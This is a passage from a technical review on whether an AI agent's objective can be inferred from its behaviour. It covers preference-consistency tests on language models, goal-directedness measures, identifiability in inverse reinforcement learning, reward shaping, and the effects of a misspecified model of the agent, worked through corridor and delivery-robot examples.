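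The softmax rule also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. An agent can violate this condition and still have a fixed objective. For example, suppose a commuter who doesn't care about colours drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the softmax rule predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, though they have no reason to drive less. A violation may therefore show only that the softmax is the wrong choice rule. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, include both transitivity and this condition among their tests of language models, and find that transitivity is high.

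Another check is to give each option a single score, fit the scores to some of the agent's choices between pairs of options, and use them to predict the rest. With a hundred options, there are 4,950 pairs but only 99 scores to fit, since the analyst can set one to zero. An agent without a stable ranking would be hard to predict with so few numbers.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found in *Incoherent Values?* that a model's choices can be predicted well and still contain many small reversals. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and had a language model write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 other statements. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one, but across 16 model configurations the win rates rose without a dip in only 59.5 per cent of cases. The same models put the versions in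 the right order 97.3 per cent of the time when comparing them directly.

Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which each step up the seven versions adds a constant to the log-odds of winning. On held-out choices, it ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.4 per cent when they shuffled the versions. The AI models' choices therefore follow the intended order closely enough to be predictable, although they deviate from it too much for a deterministic utility to fit.

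The count of perfect sequences is a crude measure of that gap. Even one tiny dip makes a sequence fail, and the lowest score, 10.1 per cent, belongs to a base model (one without further training as an assistant) whose win rates lay close to a rising curve. A model that never picked any of the seven versions would pass, because its win rates would never dip. Comparing results within one model family is more informative. Letting GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points, but the largest model scored lower than the middle-sized one.

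### Judgements about somebody else's preferences

Developers also use language models to estimate what a person wants. The model reads the person's description of their preferences and answers questions such as how much they would pay for a flight. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one utility function could account for such answers. The answers are estimates of the person's preferences rather than the model's own, so a model with a perfectly stable objective could still give inconsistent ones.

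The researchers asked the model for the most a person would pay for an item. They also gave it two items with their prices and asked how far the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose the model answers that a traveller would pay at most 300 dollars for one flight and 360 for another, and both cost 250. If its answers reflect a single utility function, it should also answer that the second flight's price would have to rise by 60 dollars to make the traveller indifferent.

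Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels to six models, 15 times each. They sorted the questions into nine groups and fitted a single utility to each group, with a free value for every item. The misfit was larger than chance would explain in all nine groups for five of the models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. The average error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question differed reliably in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, but they reliably favoured opposite offers in only 2 to 13 per cent.

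The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at any price level, and that assumption could cause part of the misfit. The researchers also did not put the same questions to people, whose stated prices also depend on how one asks. They cite earlier work which found that people sometimes report intransitive preferences, mostly among options of nearly equal value, but that gross violations become rare once researchers allow for noise.

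### Agents and devices

A system might also pass a consistency test because it follows a simple reflex. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare these two explanations directly. They describe a system either as an agent, which chooses actions to reach a goal, or as a device, which maps its recent inputs to its next action. With equal prior odds, the probability that it is an agent is

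$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{data}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}, \qquad M_g = \sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(\text{data}), \qquad M_d = \sum_d w_d\,d(\text{data})$$

Here $\pi_u(\text{data})$ is the probability of the observed actions if the system pursues goal $u$ and makes random mistakes, averaged over all possible error rates. The term $d(\text{data})$ is their probability under the reflex rule $d$, and the weights $w$ are prior probabilities.

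The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. In the agent description, each balloon is a possible goal. In the device description, the triangle follows reflex rules that depend only on its last move and the type of square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because few reflex rules would get it there at all. When the triangle ran in circles or followed walls, the device description was much more probable.

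The result depends on which goals the analyst lists. An observer might say that the wall-following triangle's goal is to avoid walls, but that was not among the four goals listed. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single fixed goal, the agent description had a log-likelihood of −92.1, much worse than the device description's −64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change during the run, the agent description's log-likelihood rose to −30.3.

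The method can also favour one description even when neither fits the data well. For 100 random moves, it gave the device description a probability of 92 per cent, with a log-likelihood of −141.6. Assuming that all four directions are equally likely gives −138.6, a better fit than either description.

In the three-square corridor, the method cannot distinguish a goal from a reflex. The goal "reach the right-hand end" and the reflex "step right with some fixed probability" both give the ten test steps a probability of 1 in 495, after averaging over all error rates. The two descriptions predict different behaviour only where reaching a goal takes different moves in different places.

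### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the pursuit of a goal with pure chance instead of with reflexes. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement over random guessing when we predict a system's actions from a utility function $U$:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_{\lambda}(a_t|s_t) - \log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

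In this formula, $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\pi_\lambda$ is the softmax policy for $U$ at precision $\lambda$, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The formula uses the softmax policy because it is the most random of all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, and so requires the fewest assumptions. Doubling every utility does not change the result, because the formula maximises over $\lambda$.

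Their first example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its MEG is 0.19. If it always does, its MEG is 0.69, the highest value with two actions. The 80 per cent mouse matches the corridor agent, whose steps each added 0.19 units to B's lead over random stepping. When the utility is unknown, the analyst searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour.

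MacDermott and colleagues let the precision be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. They suggest attaching a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than chance.

Experiments in a small gridworld with a cliff showed that the score also depends on how hard the task is. As the researchers enlarged the target area, the best policy scored lower for the stated goal, because more policies would have reached the target by luck. The score stayed higher when they searched over utility functions, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so fitted a narrower goal.

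MEG can be misleadingly low if the analyst measures the wrong outcomes, because a system that is optimising something the analyst didn't record will look aimless. It can be misleadingly high if the utility function is allowed to depend on the actions themselves, because then every deterministic policy gets the top score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues doubt that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal much. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early move leads them into different situations.

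### Does everything maximise something?

An old objection to all of these tests is that any behaviour maximises some utility. If we assign a value of 1 to the exact sequence of ten steps the corridor agent took, and 0 to every other sequence, the agent is a perfect maximiser. The shopping agent's choices also maximise some utility if we treat apples in week 2 as a different good from apples in week 1. Simpler still, a constant utility fits any behaviour, since an agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything.

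The objection is correct, so the claim that an agent has a utility function is empty unless we restrict which utility functions count. Afriat's theorem has content because it rules out agents that are indifferent to having more or whose tastes change from week to week. MacDermott and colleagues define utility over outcomes, excluding the system's own actions, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, add that an agent can hold a goal only if that goal has plausible alternatives, such as its negation.

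People can reasonably disagree about what restrictions to place on the utility function. If utility may depend on how the prompt states a price, GPT-3.5's change of behaviour is consistent with a fixed objective. But that objective would need a new term for every new wording, so it would be of little use to a developer who wants to know how the model will spend money.

Predicting new choices is a less arbitrary test. The utility tailored to the ten steps makes no prediction about the eleventh corridor. Candidate B, with its precision fitted to the first ten steps, gives an 80 per cent probability of a step to the right. Its advantage over a model of random stepping will keep growing if the agent goes on as before.

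Testing the agent in new corridors of the same shape still could not show whether it has the goal of reaching the right-hand end or only a reflex of stepping right. The developer could distinguish the two by blocking the direct path and building a detour that starts on the left. An agent with the goal would turn left first, provided it can find its way in the new layout, while an agent with only the reflex would keep walking into the wall.

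## Which objectives can behaviour tell apart?

An agent can pass every consistency test and take the detour, and its behaviour can still fit more than one objective. In economics, identification is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one objective. To study it, economists assume that the analyst has unlimited data and that the behavioural model (the rule that turns an objective into choices) is correct. The analyst then knows the exact probability of every action in every state the agent visits, so any remaining doubt about the objective is not due to sample size.

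Ng and Russell acknowledged the problem when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest example is the constant reward mentioned earlier, which fits any behaviour if we assume only that the agent takes an optimal action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give a less trivial example in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, where an analyst who knows the best action in each state can fit the behaviour perfectly by giving that action any positive reward and all the others zero. The softmax rule eliminates the constant reward, because an agent that gains equally from every action would choose at random, but many other rewards still fit the behaviour.

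### Scale and precision

The softmax formula contains the precision $\lambda$ and the values $Q$ only as a product, so if every reward doubles and the precision halves, all the choice probabilities stay the same. In the three-square corridor, an agent that values the right-hand end at 1 and has a precision of 2 behaves exactly like one that values it at 2 and has a precision of 1.

The analyst can fix either number by convention without affecting comparisons within one agent, such as whether a coin is worth twice as much to it as a gem. Comparisons between agents are harder. If one agent goes right 95 per cent of the time and another 73 per cent, the first may have more to gain from going right, or it may make fewer mistakes. O'Briant shows the effect on a small grid where the centre has the highest payoff. With payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0, the simulated agent only slightly prefers the centre,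 but when they are 10, 5 and 0, it heads for the centre and stays there. An analyst who doesn't know the variance of the random shocks can recover the ratios between these payoffs but not their size.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step also leaves behaviour unchanged if the task never ends. If the agent can finish early, a positive constant affects behaviour by favouring longer routes.

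### Potential shaping

Suppose a delivery robot starts each run in a lobby with one parcel. It can leave the parcel at the front desk, which ends the run with a reward of 1. Or it can enter the lift, where its only move is to deliver the parcel upstairs, which ends the run with a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the desk is worth 1 and the lift is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. At a precision of 1, the robot takes the lift 69 per cent of the time.

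Now suppose the robot instead receives 4.5 for entering the lift and −3 for delivering the parcel upstairs, while the reward at the desk is still 1. The lift is then worth $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-3) = 1.8$. Both options have the same values as before, so the robot behaves identically at every precision. No number of runs in this building could show whether the robot has this lift objective or the earlier delivery objective, which rewards getting the parcel upstairs rather than penalising it.

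We can construct as many such objectives as we like. Choose any number $h(s)$ for each state, called its potential, with zero for the end of the run, and replace the reward by

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The agent's reward rises by the discounted potential of each state it enters and falls by that state's full potential when it leaves. Over the run, these changes cancel except for $h(s)$, which lowers the value of every action available in state $s$ by the same amount. The differences between action values therefore stay the same, as do the softmax probabilities. The lift objective comes from giving the lift a potential of 5, which adds $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ when the agent enters and subtracts 5 when it leaves. This technique is called potential-based reward shaping, and Ng and two co-authors proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

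The two objectives predict different behaviour when the building changes. Suppose a run now ends as soon as the robot enters the lift, and the robot knows this. Under the delivery objective, the lift is worth nothing, so the robot picks the desk 73 per cent of the time. Under the lift objective, the lift is worth 4.5, and the robot picks it 97 per cent of the time.

### What a single environment leaves open

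Cao and colleagues proved how much freedom remains when the analyst watches one softmax agent in one environment and knows its discount factor, its precision and the transition probabilities. Pick any number $v(s)$ for the value of each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

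We cannot infer anything about $v$ from the choices alone. A maze with 10,000 squares and four moves on each square has 40,000 unknown rewards. The four probabilities on each square add up to 1, so the policy has only 30,000 independent probabilities, which leaves 10,000 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the action's probability, divided by the precision. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward always fits perfectly, although we learn from it only that the agent likes doing what it does. It also represents a far-sighted agent as one with no reason to look ahead. This is why Rust's evidence for Zurcher's foresight disappeared once the cost function could take any shape.

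Some predictions are the same for every shaped version of the robot's objective. If the developer leaves a second parcel for the desk, so that the desk is worth 2, every version predicts that the robot will take the lift 45 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues on which predictions have this property. Predictions about known changes to payoffs often have it, but predictions about changes to an action's consequences often don't.

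To recover the rewards themselves, economists rely on a result associated with Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). The analyst must know the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks and, in every state, the reward of one reference action. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The logarithm of the odds between two actions, divided by the precision, gives the difference between their values.
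2. The known reward of the reference action fixes the level of the values in each state.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows from an action leaves its immediate reward.

The robot's odds of 69 to 31 give a difference in value of 0.8, so if the desk is worth 1, the lift must be worth 1.8. The robot has only one move inside the lift, so that move has to be the reference action there. If the analyst knows that its reward is 2, the reward for entering the lift is $1.8 - 0.9 \times 2 = 0$, which is correct.

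Each condition matters. If the discount factor might be 0.6, a delivery reward of 3 fits as well as a reward of 2. If the shocks follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the same odds imply a difference of about 0.7. If the analyst follows a common convention and sets the reference reward inside the lift to zero, the estimated reward for entering it is 1.8. That estimate fits every run in the original building, but it wrongly predicts that the robot will prefer the lift when runs end there.

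In some applications the reference reward is easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serial fiction online. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, so the analyst can set the reward for quitting to zero. An action like this is harder to find for an AI agent, since even doing nothing may be good in one state and bad in another. Zeng and colleagues note a similar condition for language models, where preferences between responses determine a unique reward only if the reward of some reference response is known. Otherwise, the analyst can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing the preferences, so the rewards of answers to different prompts are not comparable.

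### Watching the agent in a second environment

The analyst can replace the reference reward with more observations. Suppose we know only that the desk is worth 1, and write $x$ for the reward for entering the lift and $y$ for the reward for delivering upstairs. The original building gives $x + 0.9y = 1.8$. If a robot with the same objective and a discount factor of 0.5 is indifferent between the desk and the lift, then $x + 0.5y = 1$. The only solution to both equations is $x = 0$ and $y = 2$, which is the delivery objective.

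Cao and colleagues proved the general version. If the analyst watches softmax agents with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two environments whose dynamics differ enough, the reward is determined up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. Applying the formula for $r(s,a)$ to both environments, and setting the results equal, gives one equation for each state and action:

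$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'} p_1(s'|s,a)v_1(s') - v_2(s) + \gamma_2\sum_{s'} p_2(s'|s,a)v_2(s') = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)}$$

With $n$ states there are $2n$ unknown values. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank $2n - 1$, meaning that $2n - 1$ of the equations are independent. The rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, so an analyst who knows them exactly from a simulator has an advantage. Rolland and colleagues also give a weaker condition, under which any reward that fits two environments leads to the best policy in a third, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

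Behaviour in a single environment can be enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2021 theorem by Kuno Kim and colleagues requires the graph of possible moves to be coverable, which roughly means that the agent's routes can include every state, and aperiodic. A chessboard illustrates the second condition. An agent that must move one square horizontally or vertically each turn lands on black every other turn whatever it does, so a bonus for black squares would never affect its choices. If it may also stand still, the bonus affects its behaviour.

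Restricting rewards to states has helped in practice too. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Training failed completely with a reward that had absorbed the original dynamics, but a reward learned by a method designed to separate reward from dynamics produced a new crawling gait. The method is guaranteed to separate them only if the dynamics are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state.

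Rolland and colleagues also found a kind of ambiguity that no number of environments removes. Suppose the robot's objective includes a bonus for every step on which it rains outside. The robot can't influence the weather, so the bonus adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't change the robot's behaviour in any building. The same is true of a bonus for any variable that changes independently of the agent and everything else in the environment. The bonus would affect behaviour if the agent gained some control over that variable, so a test would have to provide that control.

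### Which ambiguities matter

An analyst may not need to resolve every ambiguity. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which uses of an inferred reward each kind of ambiguity undermines. They prove that if an agent follows a softmax rule, all the rewards consistent with its behaviour rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. An analyst can therefore use any of these rewards to find out which of two policies the agent's objective favours in that environment. If the analyst sees only which actions are optimal, the rewards consistent with that information agree on the best policies but can rank the others very differently.

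Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the state, the action and where the action leads. The last of these introduces a further ambiguity. Suppose the lift stops at either of two floors with equal probability. A reward of 2 for a delivery on either floor has the same expected value as a reward of 4 on one floor and nothing on the other, so the robot behaves the same way under both. If the lift later stops at only one floor, the two objectives lead to different behaviour.

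Shaping can, however, become undetectable when rewards depend on where an action leads. Suppose the lift objective also subtracts 5 from the robot's reward, one step later, whenever a run ends inside the lift. Entering the lift in the changed building is then worth $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$, exactly as under the delivery objective. Shaping rewards that always cancel out in this way leave behaviour the same under any dynamics. They can be detected, or cause wrong predictions, only if the discount factor changes.

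For new environments in general, Skalse and Abate's results are discouraging. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, or the discount factor changes at all, a reward that fits the old behaviour may be as far from the true one as their measure allows. (The result for the discount factor excludes environments where actions have no effect on what happens next.)

The lift example shows how a tiny change can do this. Suppose the building changes so that one lift trip in a hundred ends the run inside the lift. An objective that assigns −90 to entering the lift and 102 to delivering upstairs matches the original behaviour, since $-90 + 0.9 \times 102 = 1.8$. In the changed building, the lift is worth only 0.88 under this objective, which therefore favours the desk, but 1.78 under the delivery objective. The reversal depends on two very large rewards that nearly cancel. An analyst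 who has reason to exclude rewards of that size can also exclude the reversal, so the theorem describes the worst case more than it predicts typical errors.

### Short lists of candidates

Most studies of AI agents avoid much of this difficulty by comparing only a few candidate objectives. An analyst can decide between the coin and the right-hand end of the corridor without recovering 40,000 rewards, as long as the two candidates imply different policies somewhere in the data. If the true objective is on the list, unlimited data will then favour it over every candidate that implies a different policy.

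Rolland and colleagues prove that identification also becomes easier when the reward is built from fewer features. If the analyst assumes that the robot's reward depends only on deliveries, the reward for entering the lift must be zero, and behaviour in one building is enough to show that an upstairs delivery is worth 2.

The shorter list works by assuming an answer to part of the question. If the robot really has the lift objective, the analyst who considers only deliveries will still arrive at a reward of 2, with a perfect fit and a wrong prediction for the changed building. A second environment makes the assumption testable. The robot will take the lift there 97 per cent of the time, where the delivery model predicts 27 per cent, and no reward for deliveries can fit both buildings. (A later section deals with what happens when the behavioural model itself is false.)

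Before collecting any data, the analyst can check whether two candidate objectives are really different. Skalse and Abate describe a way to remove the shaping. The analyst chooses any policy, computes the value of each state under it, and replaces each reward with what the action gains or loses relative to those values. Under the policy of always taking the lift, the delivery objective and the lift objective both reduce to −0.8 for the desk and 0 for everything else. Skalse and Abate then rescale the results and measure the distance between them, which is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the distance is zero in every planned test environment, the tests can at most tell the candidates apart by scale, and only if the precision is known.

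### Choosing test situations

When candidate objectives predict different behaviour, the analyst should test the agent in the situations where those predictions differ most. In work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, summarised by Rolland and colleagues, the analyst chooses the environments and observes an optimal agent in each, which recovers the reward up to a constant. With a short list of candidates, the analyst only needs to tell them apart, and can calculate how useful each situation would be before testing the agent in it.

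Each of the two candidate objectives predicts action probabilities for each situation. If the delivery objective is true, one trial gives it an average lead in log-likelihood equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. The table shows this divergence for the robot at a precision of 1, with runs that end inside the lift on some share of trips.

| Share of lift trips that end early | Takes the lift, delivery objective | Takes the lift, lift objective | Average lead per trial | Trials for odds of 100 to 1 |
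|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 69.0% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 1 in 100 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 0.0002 | About 21,000 |
| Half | 47.5% | 89.6% | 0.55 | About 9 |
| All | 26.9% | 97.1% | 2.01 | About 3 |

A new situation helps here if it separates entering the lift from delivering upstairs, which always occurred together in the original building. The corridor test separated the coin from the right-hand end in the same way. Moving the desk to another wall or doubling its reward would be new but uninformative, because both objectives would still predict the same choices.

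With more than two candidate objectives, the analyst can give each a prior probability and choose the situation expected to reduce uncertainty the most. One situation seldom separates every pair, so the analyst usually needs a series of tests that vary several things. The best choice also depends on which objectives are listed, because a test designed to separate deliveries from lifts may provide no evidence about an objective that nobody wrote down.

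### Random slips and random shocks

How much the choices reveal also depends on the source of the agent's mistakes. O'Briant found that choices reveal more about an agent's rewards when the mistakes come from random shocks to its preferences, as in Rust's model, than when they are random slips.

O'Briant multiplied the grid's payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0 by ten. The behaviour of an agent that slips did not change, because its best policy stayed the same and it slipped as often as before. O'Briant concludes that an analyst can recover at most the order of the payoffs from such an agent's behaviour, and sometimes not even that.

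In a simulated test, the true payoffs were 1, 0.95 and −1. With 1,000 observations of an agent with preference shocks, Rust's estimates averaged 0.99, 0.94 and −1. When the agent slipped instead, the projection method, given the correct slip rate, averaged 0.94, 0.58 and −1, and its estimates of the middle payoff had a standard deviation of 0.65 across 20 trials. Rust's estimator did worse for this agent, averaging −0.87 for the middle payoff, but its model of the agent's mistakes was wrong.

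The distinction matters for AI agents because they make both kinds of mistake. Many reinforcement learning agents explore with an epsilon-greedy rule, taking the action they rate highest except for a small share of random moves, which are slips. The mistakes of an agent trained by soft Q-learning instead follow the softmax rule.

O'Briant's conclusion is too pessimistic for an analyst who can change the environment. In another of O'Briant's examples, an agent can collect a reward of 50 on its way to a reward of 100, but only by passing close to cells that carry a penalty of 1,000. When the agent slips 30 per cent of the time, it mostly avoids the 50. When it slips half the time, it gives up on both rewards and stays far from the edge. These changes in behaviour reveal something about the relative sizes of the rewards and the penalty.

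Suppose the delivery robot always takes its best action, and the developer gradually raises the share of lift trips that end early. Under the delivery objective, the robot switches to the desk when that share passes four in nine, because $0.9 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 2 = 1$. If the analyst knows the discount factor and accepts that only deliveries count, the analyst can infer from the switching point that an upstairs delivery is worth exactly twice a delivery to the desk, even though the robot never makes a mistake.

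### Unknown beliefs

All of these results assume that the agent knows how its environment works. An analyst who owns the simulator knows the true transition probabilities, but the agent may have learned different ones. Suppose the robot believes that half of all lift trips end early when none do. A reward of 4 for delivering upstairs then produces the same choices as a reward of 2 with correct beliefs, because $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$.

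Economists usually either assume that beliefs are correct, or assume that the reward is known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the reward was 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By fixing the reward and partly restricting the form of the beliefs, the researchers could estimate what the servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction.

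Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an analyst can predict an AI system's choices in a new environment when its beliefs are unknown. They make four main assumptions:

- The system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model.
- The analyst can observe this utility $Y$, which lies between 0 and 1.
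- The system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the training environment.
- The new environment differs in a known way, by fixing some variable $Z$ at a value $z$, and the system knows this.

The analyst wants to rule out a decision $d^*$ by showing that another decision $d$ must look better to the system. In some training cases $Z$ already had the value $z$, so fixing it there changes nothing and the outcomes are known. In the remaining cases nobody has seen what happens when $Z$ is forced to $z$, and the system could believe anything about them. The worst case is that it expects a utility of 0 from $d$ and 1 from $d^*$ in all of them. The advantage of $d$ over $d^*$ in the system's own model, $\Delta$, is therefore at least

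$$\Delta \;\ge\; P_d(z)\,E_d[Y|z] \;-\; \Big(P_{d^*}(z)\,E_{d^*}[Y|z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\Big)$$

Here $P_d(z)$ is the share of training cases in which $Z$ equals $z$ when the system takes decision $d$, and $E_d[Y|z]$ is the average utility in those cases. The analyst can rule out $d^*$ if and only if the right-hand side is positive for some alternative $d$. When the system sees some context before deciding, the theorem also divides each of the two terms by the largest share of cases that could have that context.

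Bellot and colleagues apply the bound to an imaginary medical system that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 per cent of patients have a blood pressure indicator of 1. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The system must then treat patients who take a second drug that sets the indicator to 1. The bound on treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 is $0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4$, so the analyst cannot rule out treatment 0, even though treatment 1 seems the obvious choice. The bound on treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1 is −0.8.

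Two causal models that match the training data exactly show why. Under one, treatment 1 would work for 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. Under the other, treatment 1 would work for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. With the same success rates, the analyst could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of the training patients had an indicator of 1.

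Observing the system in several environments where it is grounded narrows the range, as do assumptions about which variables share hidden causes. The range widens when less is known. If the system learns that blood pressure now behaves differently, but nobody specifies how, the analyst can never rule out any decision. If the system pursues a proxy for $Y$ that agrees with at least 90 per cent of the good outcomes, the two bounds fall to −0.64 and −0.82. Without any known link between the proxy and $Y$, both bounds fall to −1 and provide no information.

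The bounds allow for every causal model that fits the data, including contrived ones, so a real system may be much more predictable than they indicate. They also matter most for situations that nobody can test in advance, because an analyst who can set the blood pressure indicator in a simulator can watch what the system does.

Even then, the robot's beliefs can make the result misleading. When runs begin to end inside the lift, a robot that hasn't learned about the change will keep using the lift, whichever objective it has. A sign on the lift door helps only if the robot understands it. The developer can check this by putting the same kind of sign on the front desk, announcing that deliveries there no longer count. Both objectives then favour the lift, so a robot that goes to the desk as often as before has probably not understood the sign.

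## What happens when the assumed model of the agent is wrong?

If the robot overlooks the sign on the lift door, the analyst's model of it is false, because the analyst assumed that the robot knows how lift trips end. Statisticians call this misspecification, a term that also covers leaving the true objective out of the list of candidates. The fitting procedure does not detect either error, and more data usually increases the top candidate's lead.

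### The closest false model

Suppose the agent in the three-square corridors goes to whichever end is brighter and cares about neither the coin nor the right-hand end. The developer runs 100 test corridors with the coin on the left. A lamp that nobody recorded stands on the right in 70 of them and on the left in 30, and the agent always walks towards it.

Candidate B, the right-hand end, fits these steps best at a precision of 0.85, where it gives each step to the right a probability of 0.7. Its log-likelihood is −61.1, against −69.3 for random stepping. Candidate A, the coin, can fit the steps no better than random stepping, so they are about 3,700 times as probable under B as under A. After 1,000 corridors with the same proportions, B's log-likelihood is 82 higher than A's, a likelihood ratio of more than $10^{35}$ to 1, although the right-hand end is not the agent's objective.

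With unlimited data, maximum likelihood selects the candidate policy $\pi_\theta$ that is closest to the agent's true policy $\pi^*$ by the criterion in Vuong's test, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}\right]$$

The divergence is an average over the situations in the data and the agent's actual choices in them. In the lamp example, it is 0.61 per step for B and 0.69 for random stepping. B's lead over random stepping therefore grows by about 0.08 units with each new corridor, while its divergence from the truth stays at 0.61.

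The objective the analyst infers also depends on which situations they happened to collect. If the lamp had been on the left in 70 corridors, the same agent would have gone left 70 times, and the analyst would have been just as sure that it wanted the coin.

### A wrong discount factor

An error in the behavioural model can cause the same mistake even when the analyst has considered the right outcomes. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 one step later. Its discount factor is 0.4, so it values the later reward at 0.8 and takes the immediate one. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would conclude that the later reward $x$ is worth less than about 1.11, because $0.9x < 1$.

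Choice frequencies make the conclusion more precise but not more accurate. At a precision of 5, the agent takes the immediate reward 73 per cent of the time. If the analyst knows the precision and the size of the immediate reward, the estimate of $x$ is $0.8/0.9 = 0.89$. After 10,000 choices, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.90. This interval allows for sampling error but not for a wrong discount factor, so it lies far below the true value of 2.

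The false model fits these choices exactly as well as the true one, so comparing their likelihoods cannot reveal the error. The error shows up when both rewards are available immediately. The agent then chooses the larger one 99 per cent of the time, whereas the analyst's model predicts 36 per cent.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

An analyst cannot avoid such mistakes by assuming nothing about how the agent chooses and inferring that from the data too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy, including all the agent's biases and mistakes, a "planner". A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ are compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Their theorem states that for any policy and any reward, a compatible planner exists, because a planner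 can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.

In the corridor, an agent that wants the coin but always takes the worse step behaves the same as one that wants to reach the end opposite the coin and never errs. Both go right when the coin is on the left, and left when it is on the right. A second environment can expose potential shaping, but no arrangement of corridors and coins would distinguish these two agents.

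Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and found that it doesn't help. They describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

- a planner that always produces the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does
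- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does.

Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs add only a few instructions to the policy, which puts all three close to the minimum. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity cannot separate an objective from its exact opposite. (The argument needs a programming language in which these operations are short, since a contrived language can make any chosen pair look simple.)

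Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that any reasonable account of a human is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is weaker for a small AI agent, whose real planner may be a short program. The rest still applies, because the degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the real pair, however short it is.

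### What an analyst can add

The theorem shows that the analyst needs something beyond the observed behaviour. Most studies assume that the agent is competent. For example, a softmax rule with positive precision excludes an agent that always errs.

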